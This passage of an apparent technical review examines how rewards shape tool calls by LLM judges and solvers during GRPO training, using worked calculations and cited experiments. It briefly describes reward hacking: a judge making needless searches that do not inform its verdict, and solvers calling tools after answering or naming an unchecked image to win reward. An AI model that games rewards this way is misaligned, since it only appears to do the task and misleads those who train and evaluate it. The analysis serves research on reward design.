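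The judge is less likely to stop calling the tool in the letter-count example, because guessing fails more often there. If one of eight rollouts skips the call, its average advantage is about +0.25. If two skip it, their average advantage is about −0.2. The judge would therefore start skipping the check occasionally but would not stop using it altogether. Solvers facing hard questions are even less likely to stop using the tool, since they rarely answer correctly without it. The judges most likely to stop are those that are already fairly accurate and whose tools provide a moderate improvement.

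Penalties on the length of answers cause a related problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that advantages within a group sum to zero, so if 15 of 16 answers earn the maximum reward, some correct answers of above-average length may receive negative advantages. The paper proposes choosing the penalty so that a correct answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage. This condition can still fail when every answer in the group is correct.

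Dropping all-correct groups from training does solve it. Xu and colleagues drop every group in which all verdicts are correct or all are wrong. In the first row of the table, this would bring the average advantage at a penalty of 0.01 back down to −0.36, counting the dropped groups as zero. *STAR* (2026), which trains small solvers to call functions, drops groups whose mean reward is exactly 0 or 1. That works for its own reward, but with a per-call penalty, an all-correct group could have a mean of 0.99 and stay in training. Filtering on verdicts, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this.

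Filtering discards a group when the judge reaches the correct verdict in every rollout, even if some rollouts include needless calls. The penalty then never discourages those calls, although they are the easiest to remove safely because the judge can judge correctly without them.

Peng and colleagues keep these groups and change the advantage instead. They divide only the correctness part of the reward by its standard deviation. They just subtract the group's mean from the penalty part, so one extra penalized call always lowers the advantage by exactly the penalty. This also gives about −0.36 in the first row of the table. The standard deviation of correctness is at most about 0.5, so dividing by it enlarges the correctness part and makes the penalty relatively weaker than its face value suggests. They ignore the penalty when every answer in a group is wrong, because training on the hardest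 questions would otherwise teach the solver only to make fewer calls.

Their experiments suggest that the choice matters a great deal. When they treated the two parts of the reward separately, their solver made 1.78 calls per question on V\* and answered 89.5 percent correctly. When they normalized the whole reward together, as in ordinary GRPO, it made 0.78 calls and answered 62.8 percent correctly, down from 71.7 percent before reinforcement learning. Only the first version set a minimum for the standard deviation, so Peng and colleagues note that normalization may not account for the whole difference. Their reward also included a bonus, which ordinary normalization can distort as well. The result fits the calculation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a small penalty for calls, and it comes from a solver, not a reward model.

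### The reward behind TIR-Judge

The most detailed example of call limits in a judge is TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained with this reward:

R = Rc × ( 0.1 + 0.9·I[ Rt = 1 and Rf = 1 ] )

The term in square brackets is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Rc is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label. Rt is 1 if all the judge's code runs without errors and the rollout contains at most three calls. Rf is 1 if the output follows the required format. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, Rf also requires the judge to make no calls. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if it meets every condition and 0.1 if it breaks any of them. A wrong verdict gets 0.

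Making a tool call does not in itself reduce the reward, but a careless or forbidden call can reduce it by 90 percent. The effect differs for each condition.

Requiring error-free code acts like a small penalty on each call, because any program might fail. In the letter-count example, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.95 after a call and 0.60 without one. If a fraction e of calls fail, and failures are independent of the verdict, the expected reward with a call is 0.95 × (1 − 0.9e). This exceeds 0.60 until about 41 percent of calls fail. If a failed call leaves the judge guessing, which is more realistic, the limit is about 39 percent.

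Actual error rates were much lower. Xu and colleagues found syntax error rates of 4.95 percent for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model with the same tool and 1.20 percent for the version of TIR-Judge trained without a teacher model. An error rate of 5 percent reduces the expected reward from the letter count by about 0.04, far too little to discourage the call. It could still discourage calls on pairs where a call adds only a few points.

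After an error, the judge receives the last line of the error message and can correct its program, but even a perfect second attempt can earn no more than 0.1. The judge still gains from a correct verdict, though far less than it would have without the error.

Where the judge may use tools, the cap doesn't penalize the first three successful calls, so it doesn't break the tie in case B. A fourth call is almost never worth making because it reduces the expected reward to at most 0.1. The judge can expect a higher reward by stopping earlier as long as its chance of being right is above 10 percent.

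**No calls on some prompts.** The rule against calls on safety and helpfulness prompts is the strongest of the three. Xu and colleagues introduced it partly to discourage unnecessary calls, and it covers about 5,000 of their 26,361 training examples. It suits case B well, because consoling messages contain little that a program can check. But it also covers helpfulness prompts that ask for a calculation or a text of a certain length, where running code could settle which answer is better. A judge that runs code on such a prompt and reaches the correct verdict receives a reward of 0.1, while one that guesses correctly receives 1.

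On a helpfulness pair, GRPO discourages a correct verdict reached after a tool call nearly as strongly as a wrong one. For example, if four of eight rollouts are correct without calls, two are correct after a call and two are wrong, their advantages are about +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10 respectively.

The rule may also make another of the paper's findings harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that judges trained only on chat data or only on reasoning data performed poorly on other types of task. They attribute this to a lack of prompts that call for tools. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which a judge stops checking when its training data contain too few useful calls. But if the judge trained only on helpfulness and safety had the same reward, any call it made cut the reward by 90 percent, whether or not the call was useful. Its failure to learn tool use would then be a direct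 effect of the rule.

**Choosing rollouts with few calls.** One version of TIR-Judge also alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on its own rollouts. Xu and colleagues sample four rollouts per prompt. Of those that earn the full reward, they keep the one with the fewest calls, or the shortest if there is a tie. This favors fewer calls without setting a penalty for each one, and they credit it with helping to make the judge faster than comparable judges that reason only in text.

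The selection doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a correct answer that didn't need a call. Suppose the judge calls the tool in half of its rollouts on the letter count. At least one of the four rollouts will usually be a correct guess, which is then chosen over any rollout that used the tool. About 76 percent of the examples kept for such pairs would contain no call. If the tool were allowed but made no difference, with a 0.75 chance of a correct verdict either way, the share would be about 85 percent. The procedure therefore removes useful calls almost as readily as needless ones. The next round of reinforcement learning can restore the useful calls, since it compares how often each approach succeeds.

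In the later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues compared their multiplied reward with one that adds the terms together. Under an added reward, a wrong verdict can presumably still earn some reward for good format and clean code. The multiplied form did better on average on their main test, by 1.8 to 5.7 points across four versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge. It also did better on the other tests, except that the added form was slightly ahead on IFBench, a test of instruction following, when the judge compared pairs. These results support making the rewards for format and clean code depend on a correct verdict. But both forms contain the same terms, so the comparison can't show whether the cap or the ban on calls helped the judge.

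## Paying a bonus for tool use when the verdict is correct

Penalties and caps suit a judge that calls its tools too often. An outcome-only reward can instead lead a judge to call them too rarely. If its clumsy early calls lower its accuracy, it stops making them before it has learned to use the tool. To get the judge through this phase, developers can add a bonus for tool use to its reward.

### Why a bonus can help at first

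Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time without a search and only 55 percent of the time with one, because it still searches badly. The value of the call is −0.05, so an outcome-only reward makes searches rarer. With a gated bonus of 0.5, a correct verdict earns 1.5 if the rollout includes a call and 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward with a search is then 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.83, compared with 0.60 without one. Training now favors searching, which gives the judge practice. If practice raises its accuracy with a search to 95 percent, the developer can remove the bonus and the outcome-only reward will still favor searching.

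A bonus also speeds up learning when the tool already helps. For the letter count (case A), the bonus raises the advantage of calling the tool over not calling it from 0.35 to about 0.83. In the idealized model of training, the call rate then grows about 2.4 times as fast.

A judge that never calls a tool never receives the bonus, so either the prompt or fine-tuning on examples of tool use has to produce the first calls.

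### What the gate does and doesn't fix

An ungated bonus pays for a call even if the verdict is wrong. With a bonus of size b, a call pays under the two schemes if

gated: p₁ × (1 + b) > p₀

ungated: p₁ + b > p₀

Like the scaled reward in the previous section, the gated version multiplies the reward for a correct verdict, but by a factor above 1 instead of below 1. The table shows the expected reward for each choice in the three invented cases, with a bonus of 0.5.

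| Pair of answers | No call | Call, no bonus | Call, gated bonus | Call, ungated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter count | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| B: consoling messages | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| C: misleading tool | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

With either bonus, making the call has a higher expected reward than skipping it in all three cases, including case C, where the call lowers accuracy. The gate reduces the excess reward in case C but doesn't remove it. To avoid rewarding the harmful call, the developer would have to keep a gated bonus below about 0.14 or an ungated one below 0.10.

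Paying the bonus only when the verdict is correct strengthens the judge's incentive to get the verdict right. A correct verdict earns 1, and the bonus for calling a tool adds 0.5. If the bonus were paid regardless of the verdict, a judge that had called a tool would earn 1.5 for a correct verdict and 0.5 for a wrong one, a difference of 1. When the bonus requires a correct verdict, a wrong one earns nothing, so the difference rises to 1.5. But this requirement doesn't check whether the call had anything to do with the verdict, and a judge choosing between two answers can meet it half the time by guessing.

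GRPO weakens the gate further because, as with a small penalty, the size of the bonus cancels out in groups where every verdict is correct. In groups of five rollouts on case C where one rollout makes the misleading call, that rollout's average advantage without a bonus is about −0.18, so training discourages the call. A gated bonus of just 0.01 raises the average to about +0.40. Dropping the groups where every verdict is correct, as Xu and colleagues did with TIR-Judge, would return it to about −0.18.

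When every verdict in a group is wrong, a gated bonus leaves all the rewards at 0, so the judge learns nothing from that group. With an ungated bonus, rollouts with tool calls get higher rewards than those without, so the judge learns to call tools more on the pairs where calling hasn't helped it.

### A judge that learned to search

Hu and colleagues used a gated bonus to train a judge called OpenRM. It compares two long answers and can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. They started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it using GRPO with five rollouts per pair. The reward was

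R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the judge chose the correct tool and 0 if it didn't. The sign function is 1 only when R_EM is above zero, so the tool bonus is added only when the verdict is correct. With λ set to 0.5, a correct verdict with the right tool gets a reward of 1.5. The judge is prompted to search papers for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones, and R_tool presumably measures whether its choice matches the type of question. The formula has no term for whether the query was sensible or whether the judge used the result.

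The 27,000 training pairs required no human labels. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with and once without the document. The label marks the answer written with the document as better. On 2,000 held-out pairs about general knowledge, science and medicine, OpenRM averaged 91.33 percent across the three subjects. GPT-4o averaged 54.07 percent without search tools and 62.80 percent with them. RM-R1, a judge that reasons only in text, reached 68.00 percent after training on the same pairs.

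When Hu and colleagues removed the tool term and rewarded only the verdict, the judge avoided its tools and predicted the answer directly, which they call lazy searching. Its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell noticeably.

The result is surprising at first, because the pairs were built to require outside evidence and the prompt explicitly encouraged searching. One possible explanation is that early searches were poor. Another is that the wording of the answers reveals the better one in some pairs, so a judge that learns to spot such clues has less to gain from searching. RM-R1 improved from 54.17 to 68.00 percent by training on these pairs without any tools, so the text must contain something useful for judging them. In an example pair that accompanies the prompt, one answer opens by stating that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic, which strongly suggests that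 the model wrote it without the document.

Doubling λ to 1 lowered average accuracy from 89.60 to 86.90 percent. Hu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the exact weight matters little. That may understate the effect, because a gap of 2.7 points on 2,000 test pairs would normally be significant if each pair counted as a separate observation. Their test may have compared only the three subject averages. Still, a modest effect is plausible, because the weight makes no difference in groups where all verdicts are correct. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time on every pair would produce such a group for about 59 percent of pairs.

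Removing the gate led to too many searches during both training and testing. The paper attributes this to the judge receiving credit for a correct choice of tool even when its verdict was wrong. That explanation fits the calculation for groups of wrong verdicts. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because the training curves plot response length and reward, not the number of calls.

The paper gives the range of the ungated reward as −0.5 to 1.5, but a tool score of 0 or 1 can't produce a negative reward. A score of −1 for the wrong tool would, and elsewhere the paper describes the tool term as penalizing irrelevant calls. If the paper used that score, the tool term was both a bonus and a penalty. A correct verdict after a wrong choice of tool would get 0.5, less than the 1 that a correct verdict would presumably get with no tool call.

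The accuracy reported for the standard version of OpenRM also differs between the ablation (89.60 percent) and the main results (91.33 percent). Weighting the three subjects by their number of test pairs gives 91.25 percent, so it doesn't explain the gap. The figures may come from different training runs. If so, the difference between runs is more than half as large as the drop in accuracy from doubling the bonus.

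The experiment supports using a bonus to keep a judge searching on questions where searching helps. It doesn't show what the bonus does on other questions, because the data was built to need outside evidence, so searching on every pair is close to ideal. On PandaLM and RewardBench, two more general tests of judges, OpenRM was right 79.42 and 77.66 percent of the time, which is competitive with other judges of its size. But these accuracies don't show how many of its searches there were needless.

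In one published example, OpenRM ran a search that probably didn't affect its verdict. The user had asked how foreign influences shaped Romania's culture. OpenRM first wrote that answer A was more detailed, then searched Wikipedia, and finally chose A because it was more detailed. Hu and colleagues present this as a success, and the verdict was correct. They don't claim that giving the bonus only for correct verdicts fully prevents this kind of reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task.

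### Encouraging calls first and accuracy second

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) train a judge in two stages. The judge compares answers about images and long documents. It can crop an image, retrieve pages from a document, or run any of 19 checks on an answer's text, such as counting its words.

In one example, the two answers gave different zip codes for the address where a consumer should send a complaint form. The judge searched the document, found the mailing address in Carson City on page 5, and chose the right answer. The model it was trained from didn't search, picked out an address in Las Vegas instead, and chose the wrong answer.

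Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 46,000 examples, of which about 6,000 concerned the three types of tool. They then used GRPO with a reward for trying a tool:

Stage 1: R = R_f + R_try, if the rollout contains a call; otherwise R_f

R_f rewards the correct output format, and R_try is the bonus for calling a tool. Neither depends on the verdict. The bonus encourages exploration, but once every rollout contains a call, every rollout gets the bonus, and the judge learns nothing more about tools from it.

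The second stage adds a reward R_a for a correct verdict:

- A wrong verdict earns R_f + R_try if the judge attempted a call.
- A correct verdict without a successful call earns R_f + R_a.
- A correct verdict with at least one successful call earns R_f + R_a + R_succ.

The bonus therefore depends only partly on a correct verdict, since an attempted call still gets some reward when the verdict is wrong. If R_try and R_succ were equal, the second stage would give any successful call the same bonus whether or not the verdict was correct. Ding and colleagues say that R_succ rewards calls that directly contribute to a correct verdict, but the formula as written requires only a successful call and a correct verdict.

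Suppose, for illustration, that R_a is 1, R_succ is 0.5 and R_try is 0.2, ignoring the format reward. In case C, the misleading call then has an expected reward of 0.70 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 1.11, compared with 0.80 for not calling. A fully gated bonus of the same size would give the call a slightly lower expected reward.

They compared this design with two simpler ones during GRPO training. A judge rewarded only for accuracy and format made about 0.7 tool calls per rollout and reached 77.5 percent accuracy. One given a fixed bonus for calling a tool made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5 percent. The full reward produced the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls per rollout and a slight decline after 54 training steps.

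Ding and colleagues take the stable call rate as key evidence that the judge learned to call tools only when useful, but this evidence seems thin. The full reward and the fixed bonus differ by only about 0.03 calls per rollout, and the average number of calls doesn't show whether the judge made them on the right questions. The fixed bonus also produced a more accurate judge than the accuracy reward did, so its extra calls can't all have been wasteful. The comparison supports only a narrower claim, that some encouragement to call tools helped this judge.

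In a second experiment, the researchers turned the tools off after training. They tested the model on ARMBench-VL, a set of 1,499 judging questions they had built to require tools, and on three tests in which the model answers questions about images itself.

| Test | Original model, no tools | Original model, with tools | Trained model, no tools | Trained model, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
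| ARMBench-VL (judging) | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V\* (answering) | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K (answering) | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K (answering) | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

The original model did worse with tools on every test, most severely on V\*. An outcome-only reward would probably discourage tool calls in that situation, so it is plausible that encouraging them early would help here. After training, access to tools raised accuracy on every test, including by 5.4 points on the judging questions. Most of the improvement came from elsewhere, though, since even without tools the trained judge was 13.1 points better than the original model.

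It is also unclear how much of the tool use came from the bonus. Ding and colleagues write that their model learned to call tools without demonstrations, but the fine-tuning data included worked examples of tool calls, which they kept only if the call succeeded. None of the three reward designs isolates the effect of the first stage. The tools may also have contributed. According to the supplement to *ARM-Thinker*, the cropping tool returns a short text with each image that encourages the model to make more calls or answer, as appropriate.

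*VR-Thinker*, a judge of generated videos that can retrieve extra frames as it reasons, also began with worked examples. Its developers then fine-tuned it on its own rollouts, keeping only those with correct judgments, before using GRPO. This selection works like a gate and has a similar weakness, since a needless call in a correct rollout becomes part of a training example.

### Rewarding the right call instead of any call

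A bonus for any tool call doesn't teach a model how to use the tool well. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a method called ToolsRL, which it tests on solvers that can zoom in on an image, rotate or flip it, and draw points or lines on it.

The first of two training stages rewards each tool call by comparing it with a known correct one. For zooming, the correct call is a box around the relevant object. For rotation, the developers rotated the images themselves, so they knew how to turn them back. The second stage rewards only the final answer and the output format, so the solver, unlike the judge of Ding and colleagues, no longer gets a bonus for calling a tool.

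ToolsRL's first-stage reward is the average of two parts. The global part is the best score among all the calls in a rollout, and the answer-conditioned part is the score at the step that the solver names in its answer. Suppose the solver has to report which of its zooms shows a particular label. Its first zoom misses the label and scores 0.1, and its second finds it and scores 0.9. The global part is 0.9 whichever zoom the solver names, while the answer-conditioned part is 0.9 if it names the second and 0.1 if it names the first.

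On its own, the global part allows unlimited needless calls, because an extra call can never lower the best score. The answer-conditioned part alone discourages exploration, because it gives no credit for a useful zoom that the solver fails to name.

The study compared this design with simpler ones, including a gated bonus for any tool use, taken from the visual solver DeepEyes. The table gives scores on rotated or flipped documents and on questions about single objects in high-resolution images, along with the unweighted average of all 11 scores in the comparison.

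| Reward | Rotated documents | Single objects | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 62.6 | 92.2 | 64.3 |
| Correct answer and gated bonus | 71.1 | 84.3 | 63.4 |
| Correct answer and tool scores together | 58.1 | 87.8 | 62.3 |
| Global scores first, then correct answer | 60.3 | 89.8 | 64.0 |
| Answer-conditioned scores first, then correct answer | 65.4 | 90.1 | 64.1 |
| Both tool scores first, then correct answer (ToolsRL) | 77.3 | 91.2 | 67.8 |

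The gated bonus helped a great deal on rotated documents, where the solver usually needs to rotate the page before reading it. It hurt on single objects, where the solver trained only for correct answers was already right 92.2 percent of the time. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled. One would expect this pattern from a bonus that rewards calls whether or not the question needs them. In the study's examples, the solver with the gated bonus often gave its answer before calling a tool, so those calls could not have informed the answer.

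The order of training also mattered. Rewarding tool scores and correct answers at the same time did worse than rewarding correct answers alone, and models trained this way reportedly often fell back on reasoning in text. Only the two-stage version with both tool scores clearly improved the average. Each of its stages lasted 200 steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training if the single-stage versions trained for only 200 steps.

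Small design choices in the tool score also affected how often the solver called its tools. A crop containing the whole target plus excess area nine times the target's size would score 0.18 if the score penalized excess area as heavily as missed area. The study gave excess area a tenth of that weight, which raises the score to 0.69. In a separate comparison on a visual search test, the lower weight increased the average number of calls from 2.13 to 3.20 and accuracy from 42.9 to 46.3 percent.

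For rotation, using only rotated images in the first stage, instead of a mix of rotated and upright ones, raised the score from 67.1 to 79.4 and reduced tool calls from 6.98 to 4.26. With the mix, the solver had learned to name the original image as the correct one without checking its orientation. Removing the upright images stopped this, but it also removed the examples where the image should have been left alone.

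Developers could train a judge with a similar reward if they knew which evidence should decide each verdict. ARMBench-VL records the page that contains the answer for at least some of its document questions, so the reward could depend on whether the judge opened that page.

### Tool use on every question, with little to show for it

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested how much a solver gains if a bonus fully succeeds in raising tool use. They trained Mini-o3, which could already zoom in on images, on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. Zooming can help with small objects, but many of these questions can be answered from the full image. They then tested the solver on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 such questions.

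The solver initially used the tool in about 20 percent of rollouts. Under an outcome-only reward, tool use fell to about 2 percent while accuracy rose to 59.2 percent. With the DeepEyes bonus, tool use rose to 100 percent and accuracy ended at 59.9 percent, 0.7 points higher than with the outcome-only reward.

Tool use may have risen to 100 percent because of how they selected groups for training. They discarded any group in which all rewards were identical. With the bonus, a group whose verdicts are all correct stays in training as long as some of its rollouts call the tool and others don't.

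The extra calls also added little new information. Partway through training, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per training question from each solver. The solver trained with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often as the outcome-only solver, but its crops overlapped just as much and were no more relevant to the question. On a second test of depth perception, the solver with the bonus scored 74.5 percent, down from 77.6 percent before this training, while the outcome-only solver scored 76.7 percent.

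They also tried a bonus that shrinks as tool use grows. For each question, it pays in proportion to

max(H − share of rollouts with a call, 0)

where H is a target rate, and it subtracts a penalty if a rollout exceeds a maximum number of calls. This "curiosity" bonus comes from Pixel Reasoner, another visual solver, and isn't gated by correctness. In principle it avoids paying for more calls once the target is reached. In these experiments, Kim and colleagues report the same trend as with the DeepEyes bonus.

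The tool may still have been useful. A solver denied the tool throughout training and testing reached 58.1 percent accuracy, 1.1 points below the outcome-only solver, which had gradually stopped using it. The researchers suggest that the solver learns from the close-up views early in training, then manages without them. But variation between training runs could account for a difference this small.

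Encouraging variety instead of tool use worked better. They added a term to the training objective that favors less predictable text whenever the solver's output becomes too uniform. Accuracy reached 62.9 percent, even though tool use still fell to about 3 percent. With the same term but the tool banned, accuracy was only 57.8 percent, so the gain seems to have depended on having the tool available during training. The 62.9 percent is the best score from any point in that run, so comparing it with the outcome-only solver's final score may slightly overstate the improvement.

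The ranking was the same when Kim and colleagues trained a different solver, with a wider set of tools, on questions about medical scans. The outcome-only reward gave 46.34 percent, the tool bonus 47.23 percent and the variety term 48.78 percent. Again, the bonus led the solver to call a tool almost every time, while tool use declined under the other two objectives.

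## Adjusting the reward to whether the question needs a tool

The penalties and bonuses described so far are the same for every prompt. A judge's tools are more useful on some prompts than on others, so a single penalty or bonus will be wrong for some prompts. Developers can instead estimate whether a question needs a tool, then reward or penalize calls accordingly. Researchers have tried this in several ways, but all the experiments in this section trained solvers, not judges.

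The problem is clearest early in training, before the judge has learned to use its tools well. In the table, running code on the letter count (case A) at this stage lowers the judge's accuracy from 60 to 55 percent. Each cell gives the expected reward with one tool call, then the expected reward with no calls.

| Pair of answers | Cost of 0.05 on every pair | Gated bonus of 0.5 on every pair | Bonus in case A, cost elsewhere |
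|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter count | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.60 |
| B: consoling messages | 0.70 / 0.75 | 1.13 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| C: misleading tool | 0.65 / 0.80 | 1.05 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

The uniform penalty discourages the judge from learning to count letters with code, and the uniform bonus encourages useless and harmful calls. Only the adjusted reward favors the right choice in all three cases.

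Once the judge has learned to use the tool, the uniform cost also favors the right choice in every case. Adjusting the reward therefore helps most while the judge is still learning and, later, with moderately useful calls that GRPO would otherwise suppress by magnifying a small cost.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, adding a uniform bonus of 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used a zoom tool made solvers call the tool much more often, both on questions they failed without it and on questions they could already answer. The paper suggests rewarding calls that turn a wrong answer into a right one and penalizing calls that do the reverse.

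### Judging need by the type of task

The cheapest estimate comes from the type of task. *AutoTIR* trains a 7-billion-parameter solver that can search or run code, using the reward

r = 0.1·r_act + 0.9·r_out

Here r_out scores the final answer. The action term r_act is 1 if the solver searches on a knowledge-heavy question or runs code on a mathematics problem, and −1 if it uses the wrong tool. A correct answer reached with the wrong tool therefore earns 0.8 instead of 1. On general instructions r_act is always 1, so the solver is free to decide.

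In the ablation, removing the penalty lowered scores on all five tests. The score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 62.6 to 58.2 percent, but the score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, fell by only 0.2 points.

The reward penalizes calls to the wrong tool but not needless calls to the right one. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, the published figures imply about 116 calls per 100 problems. The solver scored 88.5 percent with its tools and 83.7 percent when the prompt prohibited them, so those calls yielded about 5 more correct answers. Many of the calls were probably needless, but the reward treats every mathematics problem as needing code.

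People can also misjudge whether a question needs a tool. *AutoTIR* forced the solver to use tools on instructions about text length, keyword frequency and letter frequency, where code seemed likely to help. The solver's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.0 to 44.4 percent. Code may still help a judge count letters, because the judge only has to check a finished text, while the solver has to write one that meets the requirement. But the result suggests testing rules about when to use tools before adopting them, including TIR-Judge's ban on tool calls for some prompt types.

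### Comparing accuracy with and without tools

A more direct estimate comes from running a model on each question with and without tools. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, did this eight times each way, and defined the benefit of tools as

ΔS = S⁺ − S⁻

where S⁺ is the average accuracy with tools and S⁻ the average without. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter solver for images and videos with the reward

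R = R_o + 0.6 · ΔS · exp( −2·((n − N)/N)² )

R_o covers correctness and format, n is the number of tool calls, and N is the maximum allowed. Calls raise the reward when tools help, in which case ΔS is positive, and lower it when tools hurt.

The formula has two weaknesses. The tool term doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it works like an ungated bonus when ΔS is positive. It also grows with every call up to the limit. With a limit of four calls and a ΔS of 0.35, the term adds 0.07 for one call and 0.21 for four. Even if one letter count is enough to decide the verdict, the judge gets a higher reward for counting three more times. Suppose all four verdicts in a GRPO group are correct, but three rollouts make one call each and the fourth makes four. The fourth then has an advantage of +1.73.

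The solver trained with the adjusted reward still averaged 69.9 percent across two image tests and two video tests, compared with 67.6 percent for ordinary GRPO after the same fine-tuning. The largest gain was on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, where accuracy rose from 42.3 to 46.7 percent. The experiment didn't test a uniform bonus or penalty, so it can't show that measuring the need for a tool caused the gain.

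Wang and colleagues report no call counts for AdaTooler-V either. The average response became shorter during training, which they attribute to fewer unnecessary calls, but shorter reasoning would also reduce response length.

They measured ΔS with a 72-billion-parameter model, about ten times the size of the one they trained. A large model may be able to read small text that a smaller one has to zoom in on, and the estimate would then wrongly show that the smaller model doesn't need a tool. They acknowledge that relying on a single reference model may bias the estimates.

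### Counting successes with and without a call

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, used the model they were about to train to measure whether each question needed a tool. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images, on examples of tool use. They then froze a copy and ran it 16 times on each question without tools. If it answered correctly eight times or fewer, they ran it eight more times with tools available but optional.

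In these eight rollouts they counted the correct answers that used a tool (GTC) and the correct answers that didn't (NTC). The counts set a weight w for each question:

- If GTC was at least 2 and NTC at most 1, w was 0.5.
- If GTC was exactly 1, w was 0.2.
- If the model had been right in 9 to 15 of the 16 rollouts without tools, w was 0.

They dropped questions that the model always answered correctly without tools, and hard ones on which tools showed no clear benefit. The reward during training was

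R = R_acc + 0.2·R_proto + w·R_mut − 0.05·max(0, n − 6)

R_acc rewards a correct answer, and R_proto rewards the correct format. R_mut is 1 if the answer is correct and the rollout contains at least one tool call and no failed calls. The bonus therefore depends on correctness as well as on whether the question needs a tool. The last term penalizes calls beyond six, but only 0.15 percent of rollouts made that many.

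This study has the best comparison with a uniform bonus. Its control used w = 0.2 on every question, while the adjusted weights average about 0.22 over the training set, so the two versions differ mainly in how they distribute the bonus across questions. The last column below is the unweighted mean of all eight accuracy tests.

| Training | V\* (small details) | MME-RealWorld-CN (real scenes) | ArxivQA (scientific figures) | Mean of 8 |
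|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 70.1 |
| Then RL with uniform bonus | 77.0 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Then RL with adjusted bonus | 85.9 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 77.6 |

The uniform bonus produced almost no average improvement over fine-tuning. It also led to more ineffective operations, such as redisplaying an unchanged image or rotating one unnecessarily. Without any tool bonus, calls fell to zero during training.

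A 7-point difference is too large to be sampling noise, since scores from repeated sampling of one trained model typically varied by less than one point. Training a second model could still give different results. Mao and colleagues don't report the average number of calls per question. They do report that the final solver used a counting tool on every question in a counting test and a text-reading tool on 84 percent of questions in a reading test, so it had learned to match tools to tasks.

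### Penalizing only the excess

Developers can also estimate need from the training rollouts themselves. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, recorded the smallest number of searches, n, with which their solver had ever answered each training question correctly. A later rollout with m searches received the tool score

exp( −0.75·max(0, m − n) )

if its answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. Half the reward came from this score and half from F1, a measure of how closely the answer's wording matches the reference. One search more than the minimum reduces the reward for a perfect answer from 1 to about 0.74. The paper describes this as penalizing searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge, but the formula is broader. If the solver has never succeeded with fewer than two searches, the first two are free and the third is not.

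On four sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter solver made 39.6 percent fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier solver trained by reinforcement learning, with comparable accuracy. The adjusted penalty was only part of the method. During training, the prompt also contained a worked example and written advice that a language model had drawn from earlier successes and failures. The ablation on HotpotQA separates these parts:

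| Training | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Adjusted penalty only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| All parts | 54.1 | 1.62 |

By itself, the penalty halved the number of searches but lowered F1 by 2 points, so some of the searches it removed were probably useful. The advice and example account for the higher accuracy. Lan and colleagues also tested OTC, which discounts the reward for every call, and found that the model searched even less but was less accurate. This result doesn't isolate the difference between the two penalties, because the OTC prompt had no advice.

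Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that uniform penalties may discourage useful exploration on hard questions. Their method, EAPO, forces at least 2 of the 16 rollouts for each question to proceed without tools. It then multiplies the original reward by

d + (1 − d)·exp( −(c − c_min) )

where d is the share of the group's answers that are wrong, c is the rollout's number of calls, and c_min is the smallest number in any correct rollout. Suppose one rollout succeeds without a call. If 15 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer with one call keeps only 41 percent of its reward. If 4 are correct, it keeps 84 percent.

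They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on nine sets of mathematics and factual questions. Average scores were about 4 to 5 points higher than with GRPO, a relative gain of 7 to 10 percent, and the models made 18 to 25 percent fewer tool calls. Removing the adjusted penalty from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's training raised its calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. They did not include a version with a uniform penalty, so the experiments do not test the objection to such penalties.

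The savings came from searches. On mathematics, the same model averaged 0.99 calls per problem, compared with 0.96 under GRPO. It made about one call per problem even on GSM8K, where the original model was right 90.2 percent of the time without tools and the trained one reached 92.0 percent. The penalty should have been strongest on these easy questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests consist mostly of hard problems and that measuring overuse properly would require a set ranging from easy to hard.

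### How often the estimate is wrong

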